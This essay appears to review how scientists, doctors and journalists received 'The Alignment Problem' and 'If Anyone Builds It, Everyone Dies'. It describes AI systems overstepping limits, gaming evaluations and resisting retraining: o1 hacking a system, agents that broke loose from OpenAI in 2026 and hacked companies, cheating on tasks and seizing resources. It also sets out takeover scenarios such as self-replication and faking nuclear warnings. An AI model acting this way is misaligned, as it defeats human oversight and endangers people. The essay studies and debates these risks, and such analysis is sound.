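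The book's main scientific honour came from the National Academies (2022), which advise the American government on science. Christian won one of their first Eric and Wendy Schmidt Awards for Excellence in Science Communication, which went to 24 winners from 550 entries. He was one of three freelance journalists to receive 20,000 dollars, and the 40,000-dollar top prize in that category went to Ben Rawlence for *The Treeline*. The announcement doesn't name Christian's winning work, and it gives the judges' reasons only for the top prizes. CHAI's *Brian Christian’s “The Alignment Problem” wins the Excellence in Science Communication Award* (2022) identifies the work as this book. The prize is for explaining science well to the public, so a judge could have voted for him without fearing superintelligence.

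Bowdoin College's AI initiative chose the book as a "community book read", with a public event and a faculty workshop in October 2025 (*The Alignment Problem with Brian Christian*, 2025). Researchers could use a programme like this to run the kind of survey that Hormes and colleagues ran on *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, and it would reach at least some professors who would not otherwise have read the book.

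### Looking for changed minds

None of these readers says that Christian changed their view of catastrophic risk, and a web search found no physicists, biologists or neuroscientists who do. Single searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, and of reviews in statistics and psychology found no journal review besides Grabb's. These searches were fairly light, did not cover online forums separately, and could easily have missed a remark in a lecture or podcast.

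The book may have had little influence on this question. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that besides his keen readers in computer science, data scientists had taken an interest in it. This suggests that much of his audience was already close to the field. Readers looking for a book about extinction risk in 2020 could also have found a more direct one.

Christian seems more likely to have influenced outsiders on other questions. Grabb and Zeskind both wrote at length about what their professions should do differently, and neither discussed the end of the world. A possible reason is that, as Shah says in his summary, the connections between Christian's historical examples and the concerns of AI safety researchers "aren't always explicit", though a knowledgeable reader can make them. Shah saw in the starving creatures a version of a problem he already worried about, but a psychiatrist without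 that background might see only a curious experiment.

This would probably not disappoint Christian. When Hamilton (2024) asked him in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* how people in science, engineering and medicine could use *The Alignment Problem*, he said he hoped it would be "a kind of machine-learning 101" for people such as doctors and judges who suddenly have to work with AI.

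The book may also have had influence that academic citations can't reveal. A chemist who learned from Christian what a reward function is might have found a later warning easier to follow, and then credited the later warning. *A functional contextual, observer-centric, quantum mechanical, and neuro-symbolic approach*, a 2024 paper on making general AI safe, takes its account of the alignment problem from Christian and includes existential risk in it. This shows only that the definition was useful to someone already writing on the subject.

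### Do failures persuade better than forecasts?

Scientists are used to being asked to believe things that somebody has observed. Caruana's pneumonia model existed, and a sceptical doctor can check whether the explanation makes sense, but nobody can check a superintelligence that way. Some evidence suggests that forecasts fail to move technically minded people even when they can't fault the reasoning. In *A stubborn unbeliever finally gets the depth of the AI alignment problem*, someone who deploys AI in industry describes having understood the main arguments and being unable to refute them satisfactorily, but still struggling "to feel the requisite dread". The best reason the writer could find was that stories of an AI takeover rely too much on what pure thinking can achieve in the physical world.

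Christian's method can win over sceptical readers. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, expected "vague abstract arguments untethered from technical reality" and combed the book for errors. The reviewer found mostly ideas that had passed practical tests, and repeatedly noticed omissions that Christian then addressed a few pages later. The Bayesian Investor reviewer was sceptical for the opposite reason, having assumed that a book about existing AI would miss the larger danger. He came to think that the book leads readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are signs of a larger problem.

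But a reader can accept every failure in the book and still doubt that they point to a larger danger. The Alignment Forum reviewer, for example, still doubted a premise of the usual case for catastrophe, that a superintelligent machine would be a "world optimizer", meaning roughly that it would reshape the whole world to suit its goal. He thought it might be easy to build a superintelligent machine but hard to build a world optimizer. The example of Caruana's patients has no bearing on whether he is right.

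Some of the failures are also the wrong kind to extrapolate from. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that it was about 61 per cent accurate for both black and white defendants, but that black defendants were twice as likely to get a high-risk rating and then not reoffend. This can happen even when people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with a high score reoffend and 20 per cent of those with a low score do. If 75 people in the first group and 25 in the second have high scores, the program has wrongly marked 30 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, but only 10 of the 70 in the second.

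Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. This is a serious problem for a judge, but it comes from a conflict between things people want, so it is no reason to expect a machine to resist being switched off.

The starving creatures are better evidence, because their problem got worse as they became more capable. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris a hypothetical version in which a fairly intelligent machine rewarded for a high basketball score would learn to play basketball, while a superintelligent one would learn to rewire the scoreboard. If the pattern is general, making systems more capable could expose faults that testing weaker ones had missed. Still, a simulated creature dying under a tree is very different from a machine that harms everybody else.

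Another limitation, which Chestnut noted, is that most of Christian's evidence is anecdotal, although Chestnut thought it sufficient to show the danger. A statistician can't use a collection of failures to work out how many systems worked as intended, or whether the failure rate is rising or falling. The collection also includes only failures that somebody noticed. A sceptic will point out that Ambrosino noticed the asthma rule before anyone died because of it. A worried reader will answer that he noticed it in the model he could read, and that the same rule was hidden in the more accurate neural network.

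The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) offers a different objection in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the more basic danger is the power that such a system would give people, for example by making it easier to create dangerous technologies. If he is right, even a long record of machines misunderstanding their instructions is not evidence about that danger, since a machine that did exactly what its user meant could also be catastrophic.

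Another weakness of using failures to persuade people is that engineers fix them. In 2024 Christian told Hamilton that the methods used to align ChatGPT and Claude, which include training on people's ratings of answers and on written principles, had "proven more successful than I would have imagined". He added that nobody knew how well they would work on more capable models. Scientists who became worried because of AI systems' failures in 2020 could reasonably have become less worried as the systems improved, unless they had also accepted the forecast.

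## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025): its argument and the scientists who backed it

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) quotes this claim in an appeal for donations. The book's title omits the condition about techniques, so it sounds more absolute than the claim. Neither includes an estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a system. Separately, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement.

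The book's argument starts with how engineers make AI and ends with what governments should do about it. Anyone can check the first step, but several later steps depend on analogies.

### Systems that nobody wrote

Engineers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They start with billions of numbers, and a program measures how far the model's output falls short of what they wanted. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the output better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers understand the procedure and can look up any of the numbers, but that doesn't tell them why the finished model behaves as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, repeats the phrase in her endorsement, which appears in MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*

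This is the best-supported step in the book's argument, because it describes how machine learning works. Caruana's pneumonia model had the same problem in the 1990s, on a far smaller scale: it contained a dangerous rule that nobody could see.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* next argues that training gives a system wants that nobody chose. Here, as in Bostrom's argument, a machine can want something without feeling anything, as long as it reliably steers towards some result.

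The authors support this step mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it worked indirectly, by giving them a taste for sweetness. This worked nearly as well when most sweet foods contained energy. Then chemists made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and people now drink it in diet soda. Someone who knew only which eating habits natural selection favoured would not have predicted this. The authors argue that training may likewise give an AI a taste for something that happened to accompany the results its makers rewarded.

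In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, an anonymous reader with a background in academic social science and national security finds two faults with this analogy. First, if evolution had a goal, it was reproduction, and sucralose arguably brings people closer to it, because in rich countries the craving for sugar causes obesity, which harms fertility. Second, nobody starves because they are too busy eating sweetener. The first fault isn't serious, since the craving diverged from the goal either way. The second matters more, because the later steps of the argument require unlimited wants, and people only want so much sucralose.

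Actual AI systems provide better evidence than sucralose. In a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares' book, Scott Aaronson notes that such systems have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked their own evaluation criteria. The book describes OpenAI's o1 model hacking a computer system, a case the blogger cipher discusses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*. Somebody had told the model to hack the system, so the case is better evidence of how far a model will go to complete a task than of wants that nobody chose.

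More striking evidence came after publication. In a September 2026 post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate "their own mortality". This comes much closer to testing instrumental convergence than a harmless mathematical proof does. But the agents seem to have been trying to succeed at tasks people had set them, so the episode is better evidence about how AI systems seek resources than about whether they end up with strange final goals.

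### Would it ever have enough?

The book's argument also depends on the AI continuing to want more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many preferences will probably have at least one that it could satisfy slightly better with "one more gram of matter or one more joule of energy". They compare it to a millionaire who would still accept a billion dollars.

The anonymous reviewer replies that a millionaire would also accept 20 dollars but wouldn't spend the night on the streets trying to earn it, because that would interfere with everything else a millionaire wants. The reviewer adds that they dislike the mosquitoes in their own back garden but don't spray pesticides, because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

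A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose a superintelligence controls the Sun's entire output and divides it between human welfare and some aim of its own. Let *x* be the share it gives to people and *w* the weight it places on their welfare. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value to either aim, the system maximises

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

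and its best choice is *x* = *w*. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. A system that gave human welfare a weight of just one in a billion would therefore leave people more than twice the energy that reaches the Earth now.

If value instead rises in direct proportion to resources, the system gives everything to whichever aim has more weight, and people get nothing. People also get nothing if *w* is exactly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an outcome like these two. The reviewer thinks that if competing desires restrain an AI as they restrain people, "a little bit of alignment may go a long way". Nobody knows how to measure *w* in a real system, or which of the two rules such a system would follow.

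### Winning the conflict

The third step is that a superintelligence with such wants would defeat humanity. Like the agent in Bostrom's Riemann example, it wouldn't have to hate anyone to do so. The reviewer illustrates the book's reasoning with wolves. Ranchers shot them to protect their cattle, and suburban developers drove them out without thinking about them.

The evidence that a superintelligent AI would win a struggle for the planet comes partly from games. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), with Yudkowsky and Soares among the co-authors, set out MIRI's case separately from the book. They point out that within a year AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. This is evidence that machines can pass through the human range quickly. But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so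 it supports the claim about a struggle for the planet only by analogy.

The book also tells a story of how AI could cause human extinction. In Aaronson's summary of the climax, the AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and then releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days. The authors offer this as an illustration, and their argument depends on the AI having some way to win, but not on every detail of the story.

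Physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, doubts that any such plan could work soon, though he accepts that machines could outdo the best humans at nearly everything. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by a different group, but his objection also applies here. A weaker chess player can be sure of losing without knowing how, because every move takes place on the board. A takeover would have to happen in the physical world, where moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and somebody is likely to notice preparations for a worldwide attack. This objection is stronger against a takeover within days than against one that takes decades, but a slow takeover would at least give people a chance to respond.

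### Only one attempt

The fourth step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument describes a gap between two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its makers from changing its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test an alignment method only in the first period, but the authors conclude that it must "work after the gap, on the first try". Bostrom also expected people to get only one chance.

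The reviewer thinks the whole conclusion depends on this assumption, and asks why there should be nothing in between. Armies with enormous advantages sometimes lose. An AI with roughly human judgement and exceptional hacking skills might try to trigger a nuclear war by faking a radar warning, and it might succeed or fail. It might also attack too early, as people often do, especially if it expected its makers to retrain it.

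Readers who discussed the review online had two replies. First, a human aggressor can rarely count on growing stronger, but an AI might, so it would have more reason to wait. Second, even if humanity won an early fight, it would face the same problem with the next, more capable system. The second reply is better, but the reviewer reasonably answered that such a fight would give people clear evidence of the danger, and governments might then find the will to stop.

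The events at OpenAI partly support the reviewer, because the agents broke loose well before they could defeat humanity. But an early warning is less useful if it stays secret for months, and outsiders were slow to learn what had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares write that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that in August the events turned out to be much worse than the company had implied.

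### Stopping everywhere

If this argument is right, it doesn't matter who builds the first superintelligence. A careful company or country would gain nothing by stopping if a rival carried on. The book's British publisher, summarising Yudkowsky and Soares, calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and says they want an immediate halt to its development. MIRI published a draft treaty to accompany the book and later a longer proposal for an international agreement.

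The reviewer chose the book partly because it combined an unfamiliar subject, AI, with a familiar one, international cooperation, but found it disappointing. The authors admit that treaties are outside their expertise, and although they often compare AI to nuclear weapons, they never mention the Baruch Plan. Under this American proposal, made after the Second World War, a United Nations body would have controlled all nuclear projects, and the United States would then have destroyed its own bombs. The plan failed, even though the reviewer considered conditions then much more favourable than today's. The reviewer suspected that a more realistic book might have concluded that everyone is going to die.

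The authors' confidence in their conclusion is harder to justify than any single step, because every step has to be right. Suppose a reader gives each of the four steps before the remedy an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are right is then about 41 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the reader would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step. Bensinger and colleagues are a little more cautious than the book's title, writing that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Several reviewers, including Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, think the authors leave too much unresolved.

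Even a 41 per cent chance of extinction would more than justify drastic precautions, so a reader can think the title badly overconfident and still want governments to act. Aaronson comes close to this position.

### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

Aaronson studies quantum computing and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin, and did safety research at OpenAI for a time. He wrote his post in 2025 after the authors gave him a draft of the book. In it, he recalls that around 2008 he and most of his computer science colleagues thought it was "comically premature" to worry about AI killing everyone, even if it was possible in theory. They reasoned that AI was primitive and the world had other severe crises to deal with.

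Aaronson gives several reasons for changing his mind. Systems such as ChatGPT and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from training neural networks with massive computing power, and he calls their abilities the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime. Some systems behaved in ways that Yudkowsky had warned about decades earlier, and AI companies raced one another and abandoned their commitments to safety, much as he had predicted. Aaronson says it would have been better if he hadn't needed "empirical reality, plus superb writing like Eliezer's and Nate's" to make him see the risks.

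Aaronson clearly says that he changed his mind, but the book probably accounts for only a small part of the change. He puts reality first and spends far more of the post on AI itself than on anything he learned from the draft. His phrase about the writing could also cover Yudkowsky's earlier work, which goes back 25 years. He had also worked on AI safety before he read the draft. He says that readers who agree with only a quarter of the book will probably finish it "fully convinced", as he is, that governments should be more cautious, but he doesn't say that he was unconvinced when he started.

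In his replies to comments on the post, he says that he put the probability that Covid escaped from a laboratory above 50 per cent until he read a long debate on the subject, and that he now puts it at about 15 per cent. He gives no such figures for any effect this book had on his views.

He still doubts two parts of the argument. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities. He illustrates it by saying that a PhD doesn't make a person any less likely to become a Nazi. He is sceptical of the strong versions and isn't sure the thesis holds in the way that matters in practice, but he thinks the question is huge and the answer isn't obvious. He was due to debate it with Soares that weekend. The second is the nanotechnology in the extinction story, where "a large part of me still screams out" that the authors must have overlooked practical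 bottlenecks. Kaveh raised a similar objection the following year.

Aaronson also doesn't call for the worldwide halt that the authors want. In 2008 he asked Yudkowsky's circle what they expected him to do about the danger even if they were right, and he still thinks it was a good question. He told one commenter that today's requests are straightforward, such as regulation for safety and transparency and more research on alignment. He also thinks one could argue that Yudkowsky accelerated what he feared, because his warnings drew rich and powerful people's attention to advanced AI and so helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI.

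The book's website quotes Aaronson as saying that he would like everyone who cares about the future to read the book and debate its ideas. It leaves out the opening words of the sentence in his post, "So regardless of how much they agree or disagree". The quotation isn't exactly misleading, since it keeps the invitation to debate, but a visitor to the site wouldn't learn that he had serious doubts.

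Aaronson (2026) announced in February that Soares would speak about the book at his university the next day and take questions. The brief, friendly announcement gives no sign that Aaronson's views had changed since the year before.

### The other academic endorsers

The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies prints only favorable quotations, under the heading "All Praise". Eight of them appear under "Science and Academia", and none of those eight people says the book changed their mind. The closest statement on the page is from the musician Grimes, who writes that the authors' work reminds her of a reality she sometimes forgets.

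George Church, the Harvard geneticist, goes further than the other outside scientists in accepting the argument. He writes that the book "shows how we can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all", which treats the danger as real and the remedy as possible. He was particularly struck by a story about the inventor of both leaded petrol and Freon, because it shows how brilliant people can fail to see the catastrophes they create. Church has good reason to care about that lesson, since he works on powerful new biological technologies. But he doesn't say what he thought about AI before reading the book, so it's unclear whether it changed his mind.

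Dorothy Sue Cobble, an emeritus professor of labour studies at Rutgers, sounds just as alarmed, calling the effort to build thinking machines that "could kill us all" insane and arrogant. She objects to people taking such a risk, and a reader could agree with her without believing that the machines would probably kill everyone.

Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, is more restrained. He calls the book a "clearly written and compelling account" of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose" and adds, "Recommended." He doesn't say how large he thinks those risks are or mention the proposed halt, so readers can infer very little about his beliefs from the endorsement. His endorsement may still have helped the book's reputation more than anyone else's, since few people would expect a former Fed chairman to endorse a book with this title.

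Max Tegmark's praise is much stronger, but it is less useful as evidence of the book's influence because he had already been campaigning on the subject for years. He calls the book the most important of the decade and describes competition between AI developers as a "suicide race". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who also praises the book, works on AI and had already expressed concern publicly.

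Huw Price had also been worried for years, but his quotation is more useful because he makes an argument. He notes that people often dismiss warnings about AI as advertising, meant to make the products sound powerful. He replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't come from the AI industry and were writing about the risks before it existed in its present form, and he invites readers to "tell us what they get wrong". His reply answers a suspicion that might stop a sceptical scientist from opening the book, though it doesn't show that the book's argument is right.

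MIRI's release-day post includes more endorsements from people in computing. Feigenbaum recommends the book to anyone who wants to join the debate about "whether and how to regulate AI", without committing herself to regulation. Bengio had already changed the direction of his own research, but he only calls the book's scenario "thought-provoking".

The most direct endorsement of the book's prediction comes from a non-scientist, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control at the White House. He writes that the authors "make a compelling case" that human-level AI would almost certainly lead to annihilation. No scientist from outside AI quoted on the website goes that far.

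### A social scientist before and after

The anonymous reviewer, unlike any of the endorsers, lists what they believed before reading the book and afterwards. The reviewer also fits the description of an outside scientist better than Aaronson does, although nobody can check the reviewer's identity or career.

At first, the reviewer thought AI posed serious economic, social and military risks but considered extinction "exotic and far-fetched". It seemed reasonable for a few experts to study it, as a few study asteroid strikes. The reviewer also distrusted the people giving the warnings, because talk of extinction made AI companies' products sound impressive and drew attention away from the harm they were already doing. The reviewer didn't expect companies devoted to profit to kill everyone, since doing so would not be profitable.

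Afterwards, the reviewer was "really just not sure". The book had increased the reviewer's worry about existential risk but "definitely did not convince me".

Two things seem to have made the difference. The first was the authors' sincerity. They were asking for something that would cost technology companies money, which didn't fit the theory that such warnings are just hype. Price had tried to answer the same suspicion, which is probably common. When Soares appeared on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the interviewer, Jon Bateman, told him that many people regard the companies' talk of superhuman AI as a story for investors.

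The second was that nobody knows where the threshold for a dangerous system lies. The reviewer had imagined that a company would have to choose to cause extinction, but it now seemed that one might do so by accident while trying to get rich from software that automates work. The reviewer found this much more plausible, but admitted lacking the technical knowledge to be sure.

A commenter on the review asked whether the reviewer now put the chance of literally everyone dying at 5 to 10 per cent or more if superintelligence arrived within 20 years. The reviewer declined to give a probability, saying only that the book had shown nobody could rule extinction out, but accepted at least a 10 per cent chance of something "very bad", such as the death or severe suffering of more than half of humanity. The reviewer also said that if a button could pause AI with no side effects, they would "hit it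 instantly".

The reviewer found serious gaps in the argument and remained unconvinced, but still shifted substantially, from regarding extinction as a distraction to supporting a pause if it had no downsides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks evidence, and they may have a point, but evidence about AI affected this reviewer less than a better idea of who was giving the warning and how a disaster could happen.

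The account has limits. The reviewer wrote down their earlier beliefs from memory after finishing the book. The reviewer was also only a semi-outsider, who already read Scott Alexander's blog and picked up the book because of his review. A social scientist who had never heard of Yudkowsky might have stopped after the first parable. The reviewer found the parables distracting, preferred the passages about real language models, and couldn't think of anyone to recommend the book to.

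The blogger cipher is even more explicit. Cipher complained about "simplistic arguments" after 49 pages, then announced in the second part of the review that the authors had changed his or her mind. Because cipher had already criticised the book in public, this is harder to dismiss as a fan's reaction. But cipher's profession is unknown, so the review can't be counted as evidence about scientists.

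### What the institute says the book achieved

MIRI makes larger claims about the book's influence, mostly on the public and politicians. The firmest figure is its place on the *New York Times* bestseller lists, where it reached seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI also says that the authors' interviews and other appearances received millions of views, though, as with Bostrom's TED talk, some of those viewers will not have read the book.

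In its 2025 appeal, MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI didn't name them or say how their thinking had changed. The claim may well be true, but nobody outside those conversations can check it, and politicians tend to be polite about books when talking to the people who wrote them. MIRI also said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence or to know whether the politicians would act.

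MIRI also says in the appeal that strangers and friends of its staff have become more aware of the danger and take it more seriously. This is weak evidence, because people who meet MIRI staff aren't a random sample and had been reading news about AI all year. MIRI was hoping to hire someone to measure which of its arguments and methods worked, which suggests that it had little systematic evidence.

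MIRI wrote all this while trying to raise 6 million dollars, including matching funds, so it had a reason to emphasise success. It later reported that donors had helped it raise just over 1.8 million. Readers can be frightened by an argument without giving money to the people who made it, so the shortfall doesn't show that the book failed. MIRI also disclosed that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, which counts against the suspicion that its authors raised the alarm to sell copies.

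By 2026 the book had publicly drawn some political attention. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January, as the authors recalled in their anniversary post. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for a talk in March, says that politicians had cited the book in Congress and the House of Lords, and that it had made a "significant impact" on the debate about AI policy. The citations can be checked, but they don't establish the impact, because a politician may quote a book that supports what he or she already wanted to say.

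Soares also presented the argument to scientific audiences. The day before the law school event, he spoke at the Harvard Science Center, where he asked people to imagine mad scientists breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to run factories and weapons. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he said the audience might laugh at first but should start to worry once the scientists made progress. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the talk "made waves", citing a survey of the audience's views before and after. Soares wrote up the survey himself with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. It measured the effect of attending an event based on the book rather than of reading the book.

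The same update contains the clearest support from an outside scientist for the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a debate on AI with six panellists, including Soares, and ended the evening by "emphatically declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence", in MIRI's words. This goes further than anything Bernanke or Aaronson wrote about the book. But Tyson had just listened to six people discuss the subject, and MIRI doesn't say what he thought before the debate or whether he had read the book.

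## How scientists and doctors reviewed If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Reviewers disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* far more than the quotations on its website suggest. Two family doctors accepted nearly everything Yudkowsky and Soares say. A cognitive scientist shared many of their worries but thought the argument badly flawed, and a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist called the pair "just wrong".

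### Two family doctors and a psychologist

Euan Lawson (2025), who edits the *British Journal of General Practice*, reviewed the book on the journal's companion site, BJGP Life. He begins with other things a British doctor might worry about, including the state of the NHS, war in Europe and climate change. He is almost embarrassed to repeat the book's message because it sounds so melodramatic, but he finds the authors "grimly persuasive". He worries most that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that a mistake would leave no second chance. He points out that nuclear weapons were not cleverer than people and could not copy or improve themselves. He doesn't think people have to stop using AI, but he wants them to push policymakers to act.

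To show that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't just cranks, Lawson cites Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, whose gut feeling is that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. A doctor who can't test the technical claims himself has good reason to ask what experts think. But Hinton's figure is far below the near-certainty of the book's title, so it is a better reason to take the risk seriously than to accept the authors' conclusion.

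One reader, Dave Mummery, objected in the comments that AI doesn't understand anything and never can. He cited the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Lawson replied that people use the term "AI" for everything from a glorified spellchecker to a machine that could kill everyone. He could have added that Searle's argument, even if correct, doesn't affect the book's, because the man in the room could still do a lot to steer events if his rulebook were good enough.

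Mark Huntington (2026) reviewed the book for the American journal *Family Medicine* in July 2026. He has a medical degree and a PhD, and works at the Center for Family Medicine in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. He lists superintelligence with climate change and thermonuclear war as existential threats that concern family doctors and their patients. He writes that the danger goes well beyond chatbots that get a diagnosis wrong, because human annihilation would be "the pinnacle of poor health". He found the book's tone cautious and not shrill, unlike that of the predictions that computers would fail in the year 2000.

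Huntington's review is mostly summary, and he raises no objection of his own. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are not addressing current AI, although, as Collier notes in her review, their whole second chapter is about the properties of present-day systems. Unlike many reviewers, he notices that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a good superintelligence impossible. They think a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people crafted it carefully enough, but they doubt that people will do the work.

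Neither doctor says what he thought about AI before he read the book. The reviews show that a medical editor considered the subject suitable for family doctors, which would have been surprising ten years earlier. They can't show how much of that change is due to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reviewed the book alongside another for *The Conversation*, under a headline that called both "chilling". He is less of an outsider than the doctors, because he had helped compile a large database of AI risks before the book came out.

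### Researchers who knew the debate

Gary Marcus reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He has a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT and taught psychology at New York University for many years, but he has also founded AI companies, so he is a borderline outsider to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the review and responds to it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz recommends the book, so he isn't neutral, but he thought Marcus focused on what mattered.

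Marcus agrees with much of the book. He says that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that people can't rule out an AI going rogue. He also thinks that governments should be more concerned, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He still calls the book deeply flawed, because he thinks the situation is much less worrying than the authors claim. In his note on the review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he places the truth somewhere between Tegmark's "most important book of the decade" and the *New York Times*'s comparison with Scientology, and he advises against both panic and dismissal.

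Robin Hanson, an economist who first trained in physics and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI risk since 2008, read and reviewed the book on the day it came out. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) argues that the book's reasoning proves too much. If nobody can predict what a mind will want once its circumstances change, the same worry seems to apply to almost any change. It would apply to people's descendants, who will grow up in a different world with different values, yet few people conclude that they should stop having children.

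Other economists said less. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University linked to a selection of negative reviews, in a way that Mowshowitz found dismissive, but did not review the book himself. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who had written his own book about superintelligent machines in 2012, defended the book's style. He thought some complaints came from people who wanted a book for specialists, when the authors had written one for the general public.

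Two reviewers trained as physicists were more favourable. Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars on Goodreads. He thought most of its arguments were correct and important but saw significant holes in the central one. Steven Byrnes, who now works on AI safety, agreed with about 90 per cent of the book. He disputed some steps in the argument but thought there were enough other reasons to reach the same conclusion.

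The geneticist Preston Estep criticized the book in a journal review. George Church, who supervised Estep's doctorate at Harvard, had endorsed it.

### Science writers

Science journalists reached larger audiences than any of these researchers, and they disagreed just as much. The most hostile was Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. In the extract from his *Atlantic* review on the site Book Marks, he calls the book rambling, condescending and shallow. He accepts that the authors are sincere but says they offer no "evidence-based scientific case".

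Becker had already rejected these ideas in *More Everything Forever*, an attack on Silicon Valley's visions of the future published earlier in 2025. According to Lawfare's review of that book, he sees the same mistaken vision in both the hope that people will use AI to turn galaxies into resources and the fear that a feral AI will use up humanity as a resource.

He also warned his friend Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, not to read the book. Karpf read it anyway, partly because he enjoys posting scornful comments about books as he reads them. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf and Becker discuss everything that annoyed them. Self-selection evidently brings in readers who expect to hate a book as well as those who expect to like it.

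Jacob Aron, a journalist at *New Scientist*, found the book extremely readable but its argument "fatally flawed". He thought people would do better to work on real problems such as climate change. In an earlier collection, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz complains that Aron never properly explains the flaw and mainly disputes what it means for a machine to want something.

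The book persuaded two other science journalists enough to frighten them. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found the book's dire claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Anjana Ahuja, who has a doctorate in space physics, named it one of the *Guardian*'s best science books of 2025 and called it "chillingly plausible".

### Is there a scientific case?

Becker's complaint about evidence is the most common one. Barnett and colleagues make it too, though they run an AI company and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. The complaint is largely fair. Yudkowsky and Soares can't test their argument the way climate scientists test models against measured temperatures from past decades, because nobody has built a superintelligence and they don't offer a model that makes precise predictions about weaker systems.

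Kraus says only that the central thesis "remains unproven". This is easier to defend than Becker's claim that the authors are wrong, because a lack of proof does not make a thesis false. To show that it is false, Becker would need his own evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, which is as hard for him to get as it is for the authors.

Collier, a magazine editor who worries about superintelligence, thinks the authors use evidence only when it helps their case and otherwise rely on pure reasoning. For instance, they cite "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of how strange AI can become. They don't mention that developers have since made such behaviour very rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. Collier agrees that the developers' methods may fail on more powerful systems, but she thinks the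 authors should have told readers about them.

She also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. He now gives the fact that engineers grow AI systems as a reason to fear them. If he would have been equally worried either way, that fact can't be a large part of his reason. Mowshowitz replies that the new systems are different, but not in ways that change the answer. He could be right, since two kinds of machine can be dangerous for different reasons, but then the best-supported step in the book contributes less to the conclusion than a new reader would suppose.

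Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models only predict text and don't steer towards anything. On this view, the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers write and understand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online material that sophisticated prediction sometimes requires steering, because a system may have to choose experiments to predict their results. Events in 2026 supported their side, when OpenAI's runaway agents made plans together that nobody had written into conventional software.

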